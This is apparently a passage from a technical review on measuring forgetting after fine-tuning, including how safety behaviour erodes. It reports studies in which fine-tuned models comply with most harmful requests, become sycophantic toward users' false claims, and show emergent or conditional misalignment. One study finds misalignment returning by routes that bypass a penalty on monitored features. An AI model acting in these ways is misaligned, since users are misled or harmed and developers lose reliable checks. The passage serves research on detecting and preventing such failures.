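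A change in prompts also weakens the instruction-tuning results. The researchers gave base models several worked examples but asked instruction-tuned models to reason without any, so some flips may come from the prompt rather than the change in weights. The comparison between base models and their code-trained versions is cleaner because both received examples. In both comparisons, the weights may still store an answer that the model no longer produces.

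OpenMath2's result also needs cautious interpretation, because the researchers seem to have compared it with the Llama base model, which would again involve a change of prompt. The tables list OpenMath2 among models trained from chat models, but its ceilings are identical to those of the base model.

### Testing the unchanged model twice

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. Harmon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. If a model answers an item correctly half the time, it has a one-in-four chance of getting the item right on one run and wrong on the next, even with no training in between.

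Averaging over three or more seeds gives a steadier estimate of forgetting but doesn't remove the flips from random sampling, because every comparison includes them.

Harmon and colleagues checked their results with a stricter count. They took pairs of seeds and kept only the items on which both runs agreed before training and both agreed afterwards. The resulting forgetting scores correlated strongly with the corrected ones and showed the same overall patterns. For an item that the model gets right half the time, the stricter count reduces the chance of a false loss from 25% to about 6%.

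A more direct check is to run the unchanged model twice with the same prompts and settings but different seeds. The firm would compare its original 800 right answers with the second run and with the fine-tuned model. Here are two possible outcomes:

- The unchanged model loses 50 answers on the second run. Fine-tuning then accounts for only about 10 of the 60 lost answers. The standard error of that excess could be as large as 10.5, so the excess might be nothing but noise.
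- The unchanged model loses 8 answers. The excess is about 52, with a standard error of at most 8.2, so nearly all of the loss comes from fine-tuning.

The second run requires no assumption about how the model guesses. It also accounts for the lucky answers among the original 800, because both comparisons start from the same 800.

In the study, INTELLECT-2 comes closest to a rerun of this kind. Its developers trained it from QwQ-32B, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training hardly changed the model. It still lost 1.3% of items and gained 1.4% after the correction for guessing. On mathematics problems without answer options, it lost 4.0% and gained 6.1%. If they are right, these figures roughly indicate the noise in a strong model. A weaker model would probably show more noise because more of its answers are uncertain.

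The firm could also make the model choose the most probable token every time. An unchanged model should then repeat its answers, so any flip comes from the change in weights. But when two options are almost tied, a tiny change in probability can flip the answer. Sampling ten answers to each item instead shows whether the item went from ten right answers to none or only from five to four.

### Deciding whether the loss is small enough

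To claim that a capability survived fine-tuning, the firm has to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it would accept, before seeing the results. Otherwise it could choose a margin just above whatever loss it finds. The firm should base the margin on what users can tolerate.

The firm then calculates the largest loss that the data leave plausible. With b lost answers, c gained answers and n items, the net loss and its standard error are

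$$L=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

For the firm's results, b = 60, c = 55 and n = 1,000:

1. The net loss is 5/1,000, or 0.5 points.
2. The standard error is √114.975/1,000, or about 1.07 points.
3. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.5 + 1.645 × 1.07, or about 2.3 points.

The model therefore passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 2. Failing means only that the test can't rule out a true loss of more than 2 points.

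This calculation relies on both models having answered the same items. If the firm kept only the two scores, it would have to treat them as results from separate tests. The standard error would then be 1.80 points and the upper bound about 3.5, so the same model would fail even the 3-point margin. Pairing helps because the 885 items that didn't flip add almost nothing to the uncertainty.

The firm would need about 1,400 items to bring the bound down to 2 points if the rates of loss and gain stayed the same. But those rates will vary by chance, so it would need about 3,200 items to have an 80% chance of passing when the true loss is 0.5 points.

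Running each model several times can also narrow the interval. Random sampling creates about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't bias the net loss, but it adds flips, which widen the interval. If an unchanged model would lose 50 answers and gain 50 on a rerun, most of the firm's 115 flips are noise. Averaging ten runs of each model could reduce the standard error to roughly 0.5 points. With the same net loss, the upper bound would be about 1.3 points, and the model would pass the 2-point margin too.

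The test on net loss doesn't measure how many answers changed. In the recorded runs, the model that passes the 3-point margin still lost 60 of the 800 answers that used to be right, or 7.5%. If customers rely on particular translations, the firm needs a second limit on lost answers, for example 5% of those that used to be right. Before applying this limit, it should subtract the number of answers lost in a second run of the unchanged model. If the unchanged model loses 8, the excess is 52 of 800, or 6.5%, which is over the limit. If it loses 50, the excess is about 1.3%, which is within the limit.

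The interval measures the uncertainty from testing one fine-tuned model on only 1,000 items. It treats the items as independent, although ten questions about the same contract provide less information than ten about different contracts. It doesn't show what would happen if the firm repeated the fine-tuning. A claim about a method requires several training runs, because their results can differ widely. When Sun, Zhou and colleagues compared random and gradient-chosen masks, the difference in accuracy retention ranged from 7.0 points in favour of the random mask to 6.0 points in favour of the gradient mask, depending on the seed.

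### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A score change that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the model kept the capability, though developers often conclude that it does. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true change were zero. The firm's 60 losses and 55 gains would be unsurprising in that case, with a p-value of about 0.64, but they could also occur if the true change were a loss.

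Smaller tests are more likely to find no significant difference. Suppose the firm had used only 50 items, and the model lost 6 correct answers and gained 2. The net loss would be 8 points, but it would not be significant (p = 0.29 on an exact test). By the same approximate formula as above, the upper bound on the loss would be about 17 points. Treating this result as retention rewards developers for running tests too small to detect damage.

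A statistically significant loss can also be small enough to accept. With 100,000 items and the same rates as in the 1,000-item test, a loss of 0.5 points would be highly significant. The upper bound on the loss would be about 0.7 points, so the model would pass a test with a 1-point margin.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the masks, but the random mask still failed to meet their 4-point margin. That outcome depended on the confidence level. They used a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper limit the true loss would exceed only 2.5% of the time. This is stricter than the one-sided 95% bound in the firm's example. If the researchers' interval is an ordinary t-interval over seven seeds, the one-sided bound would be about 4.0 points, almost exactly at the margin. Developers therefore have to choose both the confidence level and the margin in advance.

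### What zero failures show

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. Suppose the model with protected refusals refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate is p, and the requests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.0099$$

The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. When n is large and none of the n requests fails, the limit is close to 3/n. With 30 requests it would be about 10%, and showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000. A single failure in 300 requests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

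Results such as the 0.0% attack success rates reported for SPF are hard to interpret without knowing how many requests were tested. At a rate just under 1%, a model could still comply with almost 10,000 of a million harmful requests.

The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests are not 300 independent trials, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps changing a request until the model complies, since such an attacker searches for prompts that a random sample is likely to miss.

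## Telling erased knowledge from lost access

An item flip shows that an answer changed, but not whether the model lost the knowledge behind it. If the model still has the knowledge, the forgetting is spurious, and a developer can sometimes reverse it with little effort.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference between erased knowledge and lost access geometrically. It treats each feature that a network represents as a direction in a layer's activations, which later layers read with their own vectors. Suppose one feature lies along (1, 0), another lies along (0, 1), and a later layer reads the first by taking the inner product with (1, 0). If fine-tuning swaps the two directions, that layer reads the wrong feature, but no information is lost, because reading with (0, 1) would recover the first feature completely. If fine-tuning instead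 turns both features to (1, 0), it destroys the information that later layers would need to tell them apart.

### Five tests for hidden knowledge

The easiest test is to try a different prompt. If the firm's model fails when told to translate a sentence but succeeds when asked what the sentence means in English, its weights still hold the skill. The firm should choose the new wording on one set of sentences and test it on another, because the best of fifty prompts will look good partly by luck. It should also give the new prompt to the original model, because that model's score may rise too.

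Adding a few worked examples to the prompt gives the model more help. Three sentence pairs can show the model what kind of answer the firm wants, but they can't teach it German, so success again shows that the skill is stored. The model might learn a simpler task, such as labelling film reviews, from the examples alone. Giving the same examples to a model that never had the skill would show whether they are enough to teach the task.

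A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict the right answer from a frozen model's activations. If it succeeds on new items, the activations contain the information, but the model may no longer use it. Even when a model complies with every request, a probe can sometimes separate harmful requests from harmless ones just because they contain different words, and it might do equally well on a model that never refused anything. Facts about invented people are a cleaner case because a made-up name gives no hint of a birthplace. A probe that predicts birthplaces for people it wasn't trained on must be using knowledge stored in the model.

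Brief retraining on a few old examples shows how quickly the capability returns. A quick return doesn't prove that the capability was still stored unless a model that never had it learns more slowly. Suppose retraining on 20 sentence pairs raises the translation score of the firm's damaged model from 30 to 85. If the same pairs raise the score of a model that never knew German from 5 to 8, the damaged model must have kept most of the skill. If they raise that score to 80, the retraining could have taught the skill from scratch.

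The last test is to undo a small part of the weight update. If this restores the capability, the rest of the update had left the knowledge intact. Undoing the whole update would prove nothing, because it gives back the original model. The researcher also has to check that the model can still do the new task, because otherwise the edit may just have undone the fine-tuning.

If all five tests fail, the knowledge may still be there in a form that none of them reached.

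### Invented people and a recovery test

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a retraining test that largely avoids the problem of relearning. They trained a language model from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They then taught it to answer questions about people from these biographies (Task 0), followed by the same kinds of question about 20,000 new people (Task 1). Within the first 150 steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

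At each checkpoint, they trained a copy of the model for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions and tested it on the other half. This retraining can teach the model how to answer such questions again, but not where a person in the other half went to university, because the attributes were assigned at random. A guess would rarely be right, since there were 300 universities and 100 subjects. Accuracy after retraining was close to 100% during those first 150 steps and still 96% at the end of Task 1.

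The curve for the fall averages the probability of the correct first token, while the recovered accuracy requires the whole answer to match. This difference doesn't explain the gap, since accuracy without retraining is 11.2% in the final results, which apparently also use exact matches. But the retraining used questions about tens of thousands of people, so it wasn't brief. The recovery is therefore strong evidence that the facts were still stored, but weaker evidence that restoring access to them takes little training.

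The effect also depended on how much there was to learn. It was slight with 20 or 200 new people per task and pronounced with 2,000. Lower learning rates delayed the drop but didn't prevent it, so an unstable start to training is an unlikely cause.

### Early updates and orthogonal ones

Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of task alignment, their term for a model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of task. They found that the first 150 steps of Task 1 moved the weights in nearly the same subspace as Task 0 training had, and that the two tasks' gradients pointed in opposite directions. They conclude that these steps undid what Task 0 training had added. Later steps moved the weights in a nearly orthogonal subspace, especially in the lower layers and the input embeddings.

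They use a simplified network of linear layers to explain why such updates may leave knowledge intact. If the update to a weight matrix satisfies WᵀΔW = 0, the change in the layer's output, ΔWX, is orthogonal to every original output in WX. Suppose the original output was (1, 0) and the update adds (0, 2), making it (1, 2). The first component is still 1, so the original information survives. But a later layer that reads the output with weights (1, −1) now gets −1 instead of 1, which makes the answer wrong.

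This kind of orthogonality is therefore no protection for the model's behaviour, unlike GPM's, which applies to a layer's inputs.

In the simplified network, the possible shift in the final output grows with the number of layers that change. Zheng and colleagues therefore froze the lowest layers, where the orthogonal updates were most pronounced, and compared this with other remedies:

| Method | Task 0 accuracy (%) | Task 1 accuracy (%) |
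|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Gradient projection, all layers | 9.5 | 99.9 |
| Gradient projection, attention layers only | 13.3 | 99.9 |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Freezing the 7 lowest layers, stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Rehearsing 20% of the old questions | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Rehearsing 50% of the old questions | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing quadrupled the accuracy without using any old data, but the model still failed to express more than half of the facts that retraining could recover. Subtracting part of the early weight change did even worse. Anyone relying on that test alone would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone.

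The poor result for gradient projection is weak evidence about how well GPM or OGPSA would work. Zheng and colleagues protected a single direction, averaged over ten repeated runs, and the directions from those runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.4.

Freezing can also reduce performance when the new tasks introduce new knowledge. Over ten rounds of fact editing, plain fine-tuning had a success rate of 62.5%. Freezing one layer after the first round raised it to 70.9%, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51.5%.

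### Recall that returns by itself

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the model needed old questions to regain most of its accuracy. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where recall returns while training continues on new facts alone. They trained small transformers on two sets of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, they assigned half the possible answers to A and the other half to B. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 new people, without rehearsing any old facts.

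When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly. When all the answers came from B's half, recall of A went through three phases. In a version with the usual feed-forward blocks, it fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93%, and then gradually declined to 75%. Recall of B barely changed during the first drop.

A simpler version without those blocks fell further, to 12%. Even then, 86% of A's correct answers ranked first among the answers in A's half, where a random guess would be right less than 2% of the time. The model still distinguished A's facts from one another, but it ranked answers from the other half higher.

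### A shared shift that normalisation withdraws

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a two-layer network that stores each fact as a link between a key, which stands for the question, and an answer. The key of fact i is

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is random and specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state h = W₁k. A normalisation step rescales h to a fixed length, and the second layer scores the possible answers. The model needs three ingredients to reproduce the phases: shared structure in the keys, new answers concentrated in one half of the vocabulary, and normalisation.

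The first two cause the collapse. At the start of fine-tuning, the model spreads its guesses for the new facts over both halves, while every right answer lies in one. The errors therefore have a component in common. Because all keys overlap by about α, each gradient step writes that component into every hidden state:

$$\dot h_a\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here the left side is the speed at which an old fact's hidden state moves, and δ̄ is the average error gradient of the new facts. All the old states move together towards the new answers' half, so A's answers score lower than the new ones, although the distances between the old states hardly change.

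Normalisation first deepens the collapse and then reverses it. Let s be the length of the shared shift and σ the length of the part of a hidden state that is specific to its fact. After normalisation, the specific part makes up σ/√(s² + σ²) of the total length. If σ is 1 and s grows from 0 to 3, this falls from 1 to 0.32. At first that helps training, because the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, the shift gets in their way, and gradient descent reduces it. In the simplified equation of the paper, the shift grows or shrinks according to the sign of

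$$\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{sh}}-s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}}$$

where γ_sh and γ_ind measure how strongly the shared direction and the specific parts favour the right answers to the new questions. The first is soon close to zero. The second starts negative and turns positive as the model learns, which reverses the shift and brings the old facts back. Without normalisation, the γ_ind term disappears and the collapse is permanent.

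Erosion has a separate cause. Each old key also overlaps slightly with individual new keys, so each old state changes slightly in its own way, and nothing in training reverses these changes. When the model gets a fact from A wrong, it gives the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

This has an awkward consequence for projection. Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from every update in the two-layer network:

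$$\Delta W_1\leftarrow\Delta W_1(I-\mu\mu^\top)$$

This projection is the same operation as GPM's, with μ as the only protected direction. It prevented the collapse completely, whereas recall without it fell to 17%. But after 5,000 steps, recall was 45% with the projection and 51% without it. Anyone who tested recall at the low point would have concluded that the projection saved most of the old facts, when it had only prevented a temporary loss of access. Rehearsing 16 of the 128 old facts produced a milder version of the same pattern. It raised the lowest recall of the unrehearsed facts from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

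### Removing one direction from a language model's update

The small transformers were designed to meet the conditions, so Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model trained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 real facts, such as which company makes a product. The model recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. One set of runs taught it facts about invented people, and another taught it the manufacturers of unfamiliar real products. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old answer.

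At various checkpoints, they computed the total change in each of 112 weight matrices and subtracted its largest singular component, which held about 15% of the change's squared size. As a control, they subtracted a random rank-one matrix of the same size. They restored the trained weights before training continued, so the edits didn't affect later steps. The table shows recall in percent:

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Largest direction removed | Random direction removed | New facts, as trained | Largest direction removed |
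|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

At step 80 in the runs with invented people, the edit raised recall of the old facts from 28% to 77%. The model had learned almost none of the new facts by then. The edit used no old facts, so the recalled answers must have come from the weights.

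The random control is weak because it matches the removed component only in size and rank. The drop in recall of the new facts is a more serious concern, since the edit might have worked by partly undoing the fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues therefore compared each edited model with the point in ordinary training where recall of the new facts was the same. For real products, when both models recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one 73%. When both recalled 66% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and the ordinary one 72%. The edit did more than undo the fine-tuning, but by the later point its advantage was much smaller than the raw difference of 24 points in the table.

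Recall of the old facts recovered without an edit only when the new facts were about invented people. When they were about real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. The researchers suggest that a product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared direction remains useful and training never reverses the shift. If so, fine-tuning on realistic data may often block access to knowledge without later restoring it. They acknowledge that the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

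### When a single checkpoint misleads

A developer who tests only once, when performance is near its lowest, will overestimate the lasting damage. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in a row. Its score on classifying the tone of financial statements was 71% after it learned that task, 0% after the fifth task, and 62% after the sixth. Guessing would score well above zero, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form. Unlike most examples of the stability gap, this drop was visible at the end of a task.

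Testing too early can mislead in the other direction. In the first 25 to 30 steps of fine-tuning, OLMo's recall of old facts rose from 87% to about 93%, shortly before it collapsed. The model had not learned anything about those facts. Fine-tuning had made answers in general more likely, and each newly correct answer had already ranked above the other possible answers but below a continuation that wasn't an answer. A good score after a recovery can also mislead if erosion is still under way, as when recall in the small transformer fell from 93% to 75%.

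The number of training steps is a poor guide to when the collapse will reach its lowest point. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved that point from step 34 to step 100 in the simpler transformer, but each time the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, the lowest point came only when the model had learned 89%. A developer therefore needs several checkpoints, including some from well after the new task's score has levelled off. Running a recovery test at each one, alongside the ordinary test, helps to distinguish hidden knowledge from eroded knowledge.

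### When stored knowledge is not enough

If the insurance firm's model still has its knowledge of German, a better prompt or a short round of retraining may restore its translations. The firm could then reasonably claim that a stated procedure recovers the skill, but not that the model still translates as before, because customers will get bad translations until someone applies the fix.

Recoverability is much less valuable for refusals. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten passes on ten examples that cast it as an "absolutely obedient agent", and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0% to 99.8%. They then trained it for ten passes on ten refusals that the original model had written for other harmful requests, and the share fell to 0.77%. The researchers take this as evidence that the safety training had survived the first round of fine-tuning.

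The researchers didn't run the control needed to support that conclusion, which is to train a version of the model without safety training on the same ten refusals. Refusal is a general habit, unlike facts about invented people's universities, so ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch. They might also teach the model to refuse harmless requests. One of the ten refuses to explain how to evict a tenant legally, and the researchers didn't test whether the retrained model still answered harmless requests.

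Before the repair, the model complied with almost every harmful request, so it was unsafe even if a perfect control would have shown that its weights still held the refusals. Someone who wants a translation may try another prompt when the first one fails, but nobody seeking help with a crime has a reason to look for wording that brings a refusal back. A claim that refusals survived must therefore be based on how the model behaves in the form people will use. Developers can use evidence of stored refusals to judge how easy the repair may be, but they still need to test the repaired model.

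## Retention that fails on other tests or after more training

A model can have a passing score for a capability it has lost. This happens when the test measures some other ability, when it resembles the reference data too closely, or when training continues after the test. This error is more dangerous than a failing score for a model whose weights still hold the knowledge, because a developer who sees a stable score has no reason to look further.

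### Tests of another ability

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 256 safety examples, after which it refused every harmful request in their test. They then fine-tuned it for five epochs on either 100 or 5,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, training all the weights in some runs and a LoRA adapter in others. BoolQ, in the table below, is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Training | Measure (%) | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
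|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | Attack success rate | 0.0 | 72.4 | 69.4 |
| | BoolQ | 85.4 | 85.2 | 80.2 |
| | MMLU | 74.0 | 70.9 | 49.3 |
| LoRA | Attack success rate | 0.0 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| | BoolQ | 85.4 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| | MMLU | 74.0 | 74.1 | 71.6 |

After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the BoolQ score fell by only 0.2 points, but the model complied with 72.4% of harmful requests. With LoRA and 5,000 examples, the BoolQ score rose by two points while refusals fell by a fifth. Both models would have passed a check for general damage that relied on BoolQ.

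Testing on science questions would have given a little more warning, since Guo and colleagues put the loss there at about 10%. In Qwen the loss was only 4.7 points, less than in Llama, while the attack success rate in a version trained on 10,000 safety examples rose from zero to 67.5%. These two changes aren't directly comparable, because a small change in probabilities at the start of a reply can turn a refusal into compliance. General ability sometimes fell sharply too, as when full training on 100 examples lowered the standard Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%.

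Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call routing. They argue that the model still recognises a harmful request, but fine-tuning disturbs the late layers that turn this recognition into a refusal. In part of the last layer, fine-tuning multiplied the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix by 11.2 for refusals and by 1.2 for science questions, so refusals became much more sensitive to small weight changes.

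Their causal test is weak evidence of where the damage occurred. Copying the last layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words over compliance words. But that activation determines nearly everything about the next token, so copying it would have restored the preference wherever the damage was.

They also found that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 harmless ones. Like Zheng and colleagues, they didn't try the same repair on a model without safety training.

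### Two kinds of harm that don't coincide

A test of one kind of safe behaviour can miss damage to another. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on code with hidden security flaws. They also trained the same models on secure code, so that they could subtract any harm caused by training on code in general. They measured broad misalignment with 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception and power, and measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common false beliefs.

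Truthfulness fell in 13 combinations of model and random seed, and broad misalignment appeared in 7. Only 5 of the 15 affected combinations showed both, so the misalignment test alone would have missed 8 and TruthfulQA alone would have missed 2. The true overlap may be somewhat larger, because Schreiber and Goldstein counted only statistically significant changes, and a real change can fall short of significance on a noisy test.

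Their remedy is to stop training early. In five of the seven misaligned cases, they found a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. But when to stop depends on the test. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a large open model, passed the misalignment test until step 36 of 40, when it had learned 98.5% of the task. They would have had to stop the same run at step 3, with 5.9% of the task learned, to keep the model from becoming less truthful.

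Early stopping worked less well when the new task was closer to the behaviour under test. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on the sentence test, but only 7 lost truthfulness. No checkpoint avoided the misalignment while keeping 90% of the performance on the new task.

A developer who wants to protect both behaviours has to test both at every checkpoint and choose a checkpoint that passes both tests. If none does, as with DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the developer has to give up part of the new task or use another method.

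### Reference data that resemble the test

Even a test of the right behaviour can be too easy if its items resemble the reference data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, to find greatest common divisors. Every answer that a user proposed in the training data was correct, and the model confirmed it. The model became better at mathematics but also sycophantic, agreeing with users' false claims even when it could give the right answer. The sycophancy spread to other mathematics and, more weakly, to questions about capital cities and medical advice.

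To prevent this, they added reference data in which the assistant corrects false claims. The model stopped agreeing with false claims about greatest common divisors only when the corrections were also about greatest common divisors, not more distant subjects. If a developer had used corrections about capital cities both to protect the model and to test it, the model could have passed the test while still agreeing with false mathematical claims.

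The protection can be narrow, as a smaller experiment by Azarbal and colleagues shows. They taught the model to assign colours to points by a rule that depended on a trigger word. When they reversed the rule for words about positive emotions, accuracy fell to zero for every other category of words. Adding 20 points with a single word from another category restored the right colours for that word, but usually not for other words in its category. A test that used new points with the same word would have missed this failure.

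Using five words instead of one often helped other categories too. Negative emotions, the category closest to the reversed one, recovered most slowly. This suggests that the abilities most like the new task are the hardest to protect, so a test should include some of them.

The insurance firm should therefore hold out whole kinds of text for testing. If it takes its protected directions from everyday sentences, it should test translation on contracts, medical reports and, above all, insurance claims, which are closest to the new task. In a similar test, GuardSpace's protection carried over to prompts about disability, a subject missing from its reference data.

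### Directions, penalties and mixed-in data

Azarbal and colleagues also compared gradient projection with simpler defences. One was a KL penalty, which increases the loss as the model's output probabilities on the reference data move away from their original values. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

In the sycophancy experiment, gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical ability and resistance to false claims, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals over six training runs were wide. In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on harmful medical advice, and about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers were used to keep its behaviour good elsewhere. The KL penalty and DPO did best in this experiment.

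SafeLoRA, which projects an adapter onto the weight difference between an aligned model and its base model, did poorly in both experiments. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that this difference captures refusal but not resistance to sycophancy, and that further training may even have weakened that resistance. This fits the doubts Ponkshe and colleagues raised about directions taken from alignment weights.

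*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison but includes no projection method. Its direction-based method is persona steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training so that the weights change less toward producing it. Nadaf's persona experiment instead removed such directions.

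They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. The aim was to let the model learn these answers while preventing misalignment on general questions. The table gives averages over the four sets, calculated from the published results:

| Defence | Misaligned general answers (%) | Harmful answers in the trained domain (%) | Incoherent general answers (%) |
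|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Persona steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| 5% random general examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| 5% selected general examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

Persona steering gave the lowest rate of broad misalignment, but the model learned much less of the new task. Mixing in selected examples worked almost as well and did not reduce performance in the trained domain. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and they left out refusals. The misaligned models used for selection were trained on the other three domains, so the protection carried over to a domain that played no part in the selection.

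Each number comes from a single training run, and the ranking of the methods changed with model size. On Qwen2.5-32B, broad misalignment averaged 0.6% with persona steering, 2.8% with the KL penalty and 4.5% with the selected examples. Persona steering also lowered harmful answers in the trained domain from 44.4% to 13.1%.

The drawbacks also depended on the new task. With the KL penalty, the smaller model couldn't learn arithmetic with swapped symbol meanings. It scored 0% on the first level of this task, compared with 30% after plain fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the new task's own examples, where it directly opposes learning. Azarbal and colleagues computed it on separate reference data, which leaves the model freer to change its answers on the new task.

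Persona steering failed in reinforcement learning. A smaller Qwen model's score on school mathematics rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a defence, but fell to 38.3% with steering at the strength used in the table.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether mixing in other data helps. Azarbal and colleagues found that adding their 300 or so answers slightly worsened general behaviour, while Kaczér and colleagues found that adding about 270 random examples lowered misalignment after medical training from 19.8% to 4.4%. Variety may explain the difference, since the 270 examples covered many subjects and Azarbal and colleagues also had better results with a more diverse set. But the studies also used different models and definitions of misalignment. On a scale from 0 to 100, Azarbal and colleagues counted every answer below 80 as misaligned, whereas Kaczér and colleagues counted only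 coherent answers below 30.

A model that does well on general questions may also still be misaligned on other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that when harmless data is mixed into harmful training data, a model can show no misalignment on the usual tests but remain misaligned on prompts that resemble the harmful data. Models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a format used in programming. Training on harmless data after the harmful data had the same weakness.

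The test set therefore needs unrelated questions that share the style or format of the fine-tuning data. For the insurance firm, one such question could be a translation request laid out like a claims summary.

### When misalignment comes back

Protection can also pass every test at the end of a short training run and fail in a longer one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to stop emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by restraining a few internal features. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept 20 features for which strengthening or weakening the feature could make the original model misbehave, and the opposite change could partly repair a misaligned model.

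Let z be a feature's activation during training and z⁰ its activation in the original model. The method adds this penalty, averaged over the tokens of the training answers:

$$\lambda\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(z_k-z_k^0,\,0)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(z_k^0-z_k,\,0)^2\right]$$

K⁺ contains the features that rise in a misaligned model, and K⁻ contains those that fall. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction.

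The main experiments used one pass through 5,900 examples of bad advice in a single field, in batches of 64, or about 92 updates. After training on bad financial advice without a penalty, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned. With a penalty of λ = 1,000, 21% were misaligned. With λ = 100,000, only 2.8% were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent. Across six fields, penalising the same 20 features reduced misalignment by up to 95% compared with training without the penalty. With λ = 13,000, the reduction was 93%, and the model still gave almost as much bad advice in the field it was trained on as it did without the penalty. Penalising 20 random features had no effect.

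Ustaomeroglu and Qu then trained for longer, and after two passes, or about 184 updates, a model with λ = 3,000 gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. Misalignment returned gradually at stronger settings too. The longer runs aren't exact continuations of the shorter ones because they used a constant learning rate instead of one that fell to zero. However, the total learning rate over the first pass was about the same.

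The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features remained under control while the behaviour came back. A hard constraint on the same features would probably not have helped, because the model seems to have recovered the behaviour without relying on them. This failure differs from curvature drift, in which the weights move into the protected directions.

Several experiments point to where that route lies:

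- Freezing every layer after the twentieth, where the penalty applied, didn't stop misalignment from returning. The later layers were therefore not necessary for it.
- Replacing the twentieth layer's activations with those of the original model, for each token as the model wrote it, reduced misalignment to 0%. The harmful signal was thus already present at that layer.
- A new search found other features in the same layer that could still steer the model, with about 60% of the average effect of the first set.
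- Penalising old and new features together, 100 in all, kept misalignment lower in the longer runs.

This evidence favours other features at or before the twentieth layer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu thought it unlikely that the original features had changed their meaning during training, partly because the autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's activations well. But good reconstruction doesn't show that each feature still has the same effect on behaviour, so some change of meaning remains possible.

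The remedy is to keep looking for new routes as training continues and extend the protection to cover them. Nadaf's projection lasted through a second pass, but it also removed the bad advice in the trained domain, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu aimed to keep.

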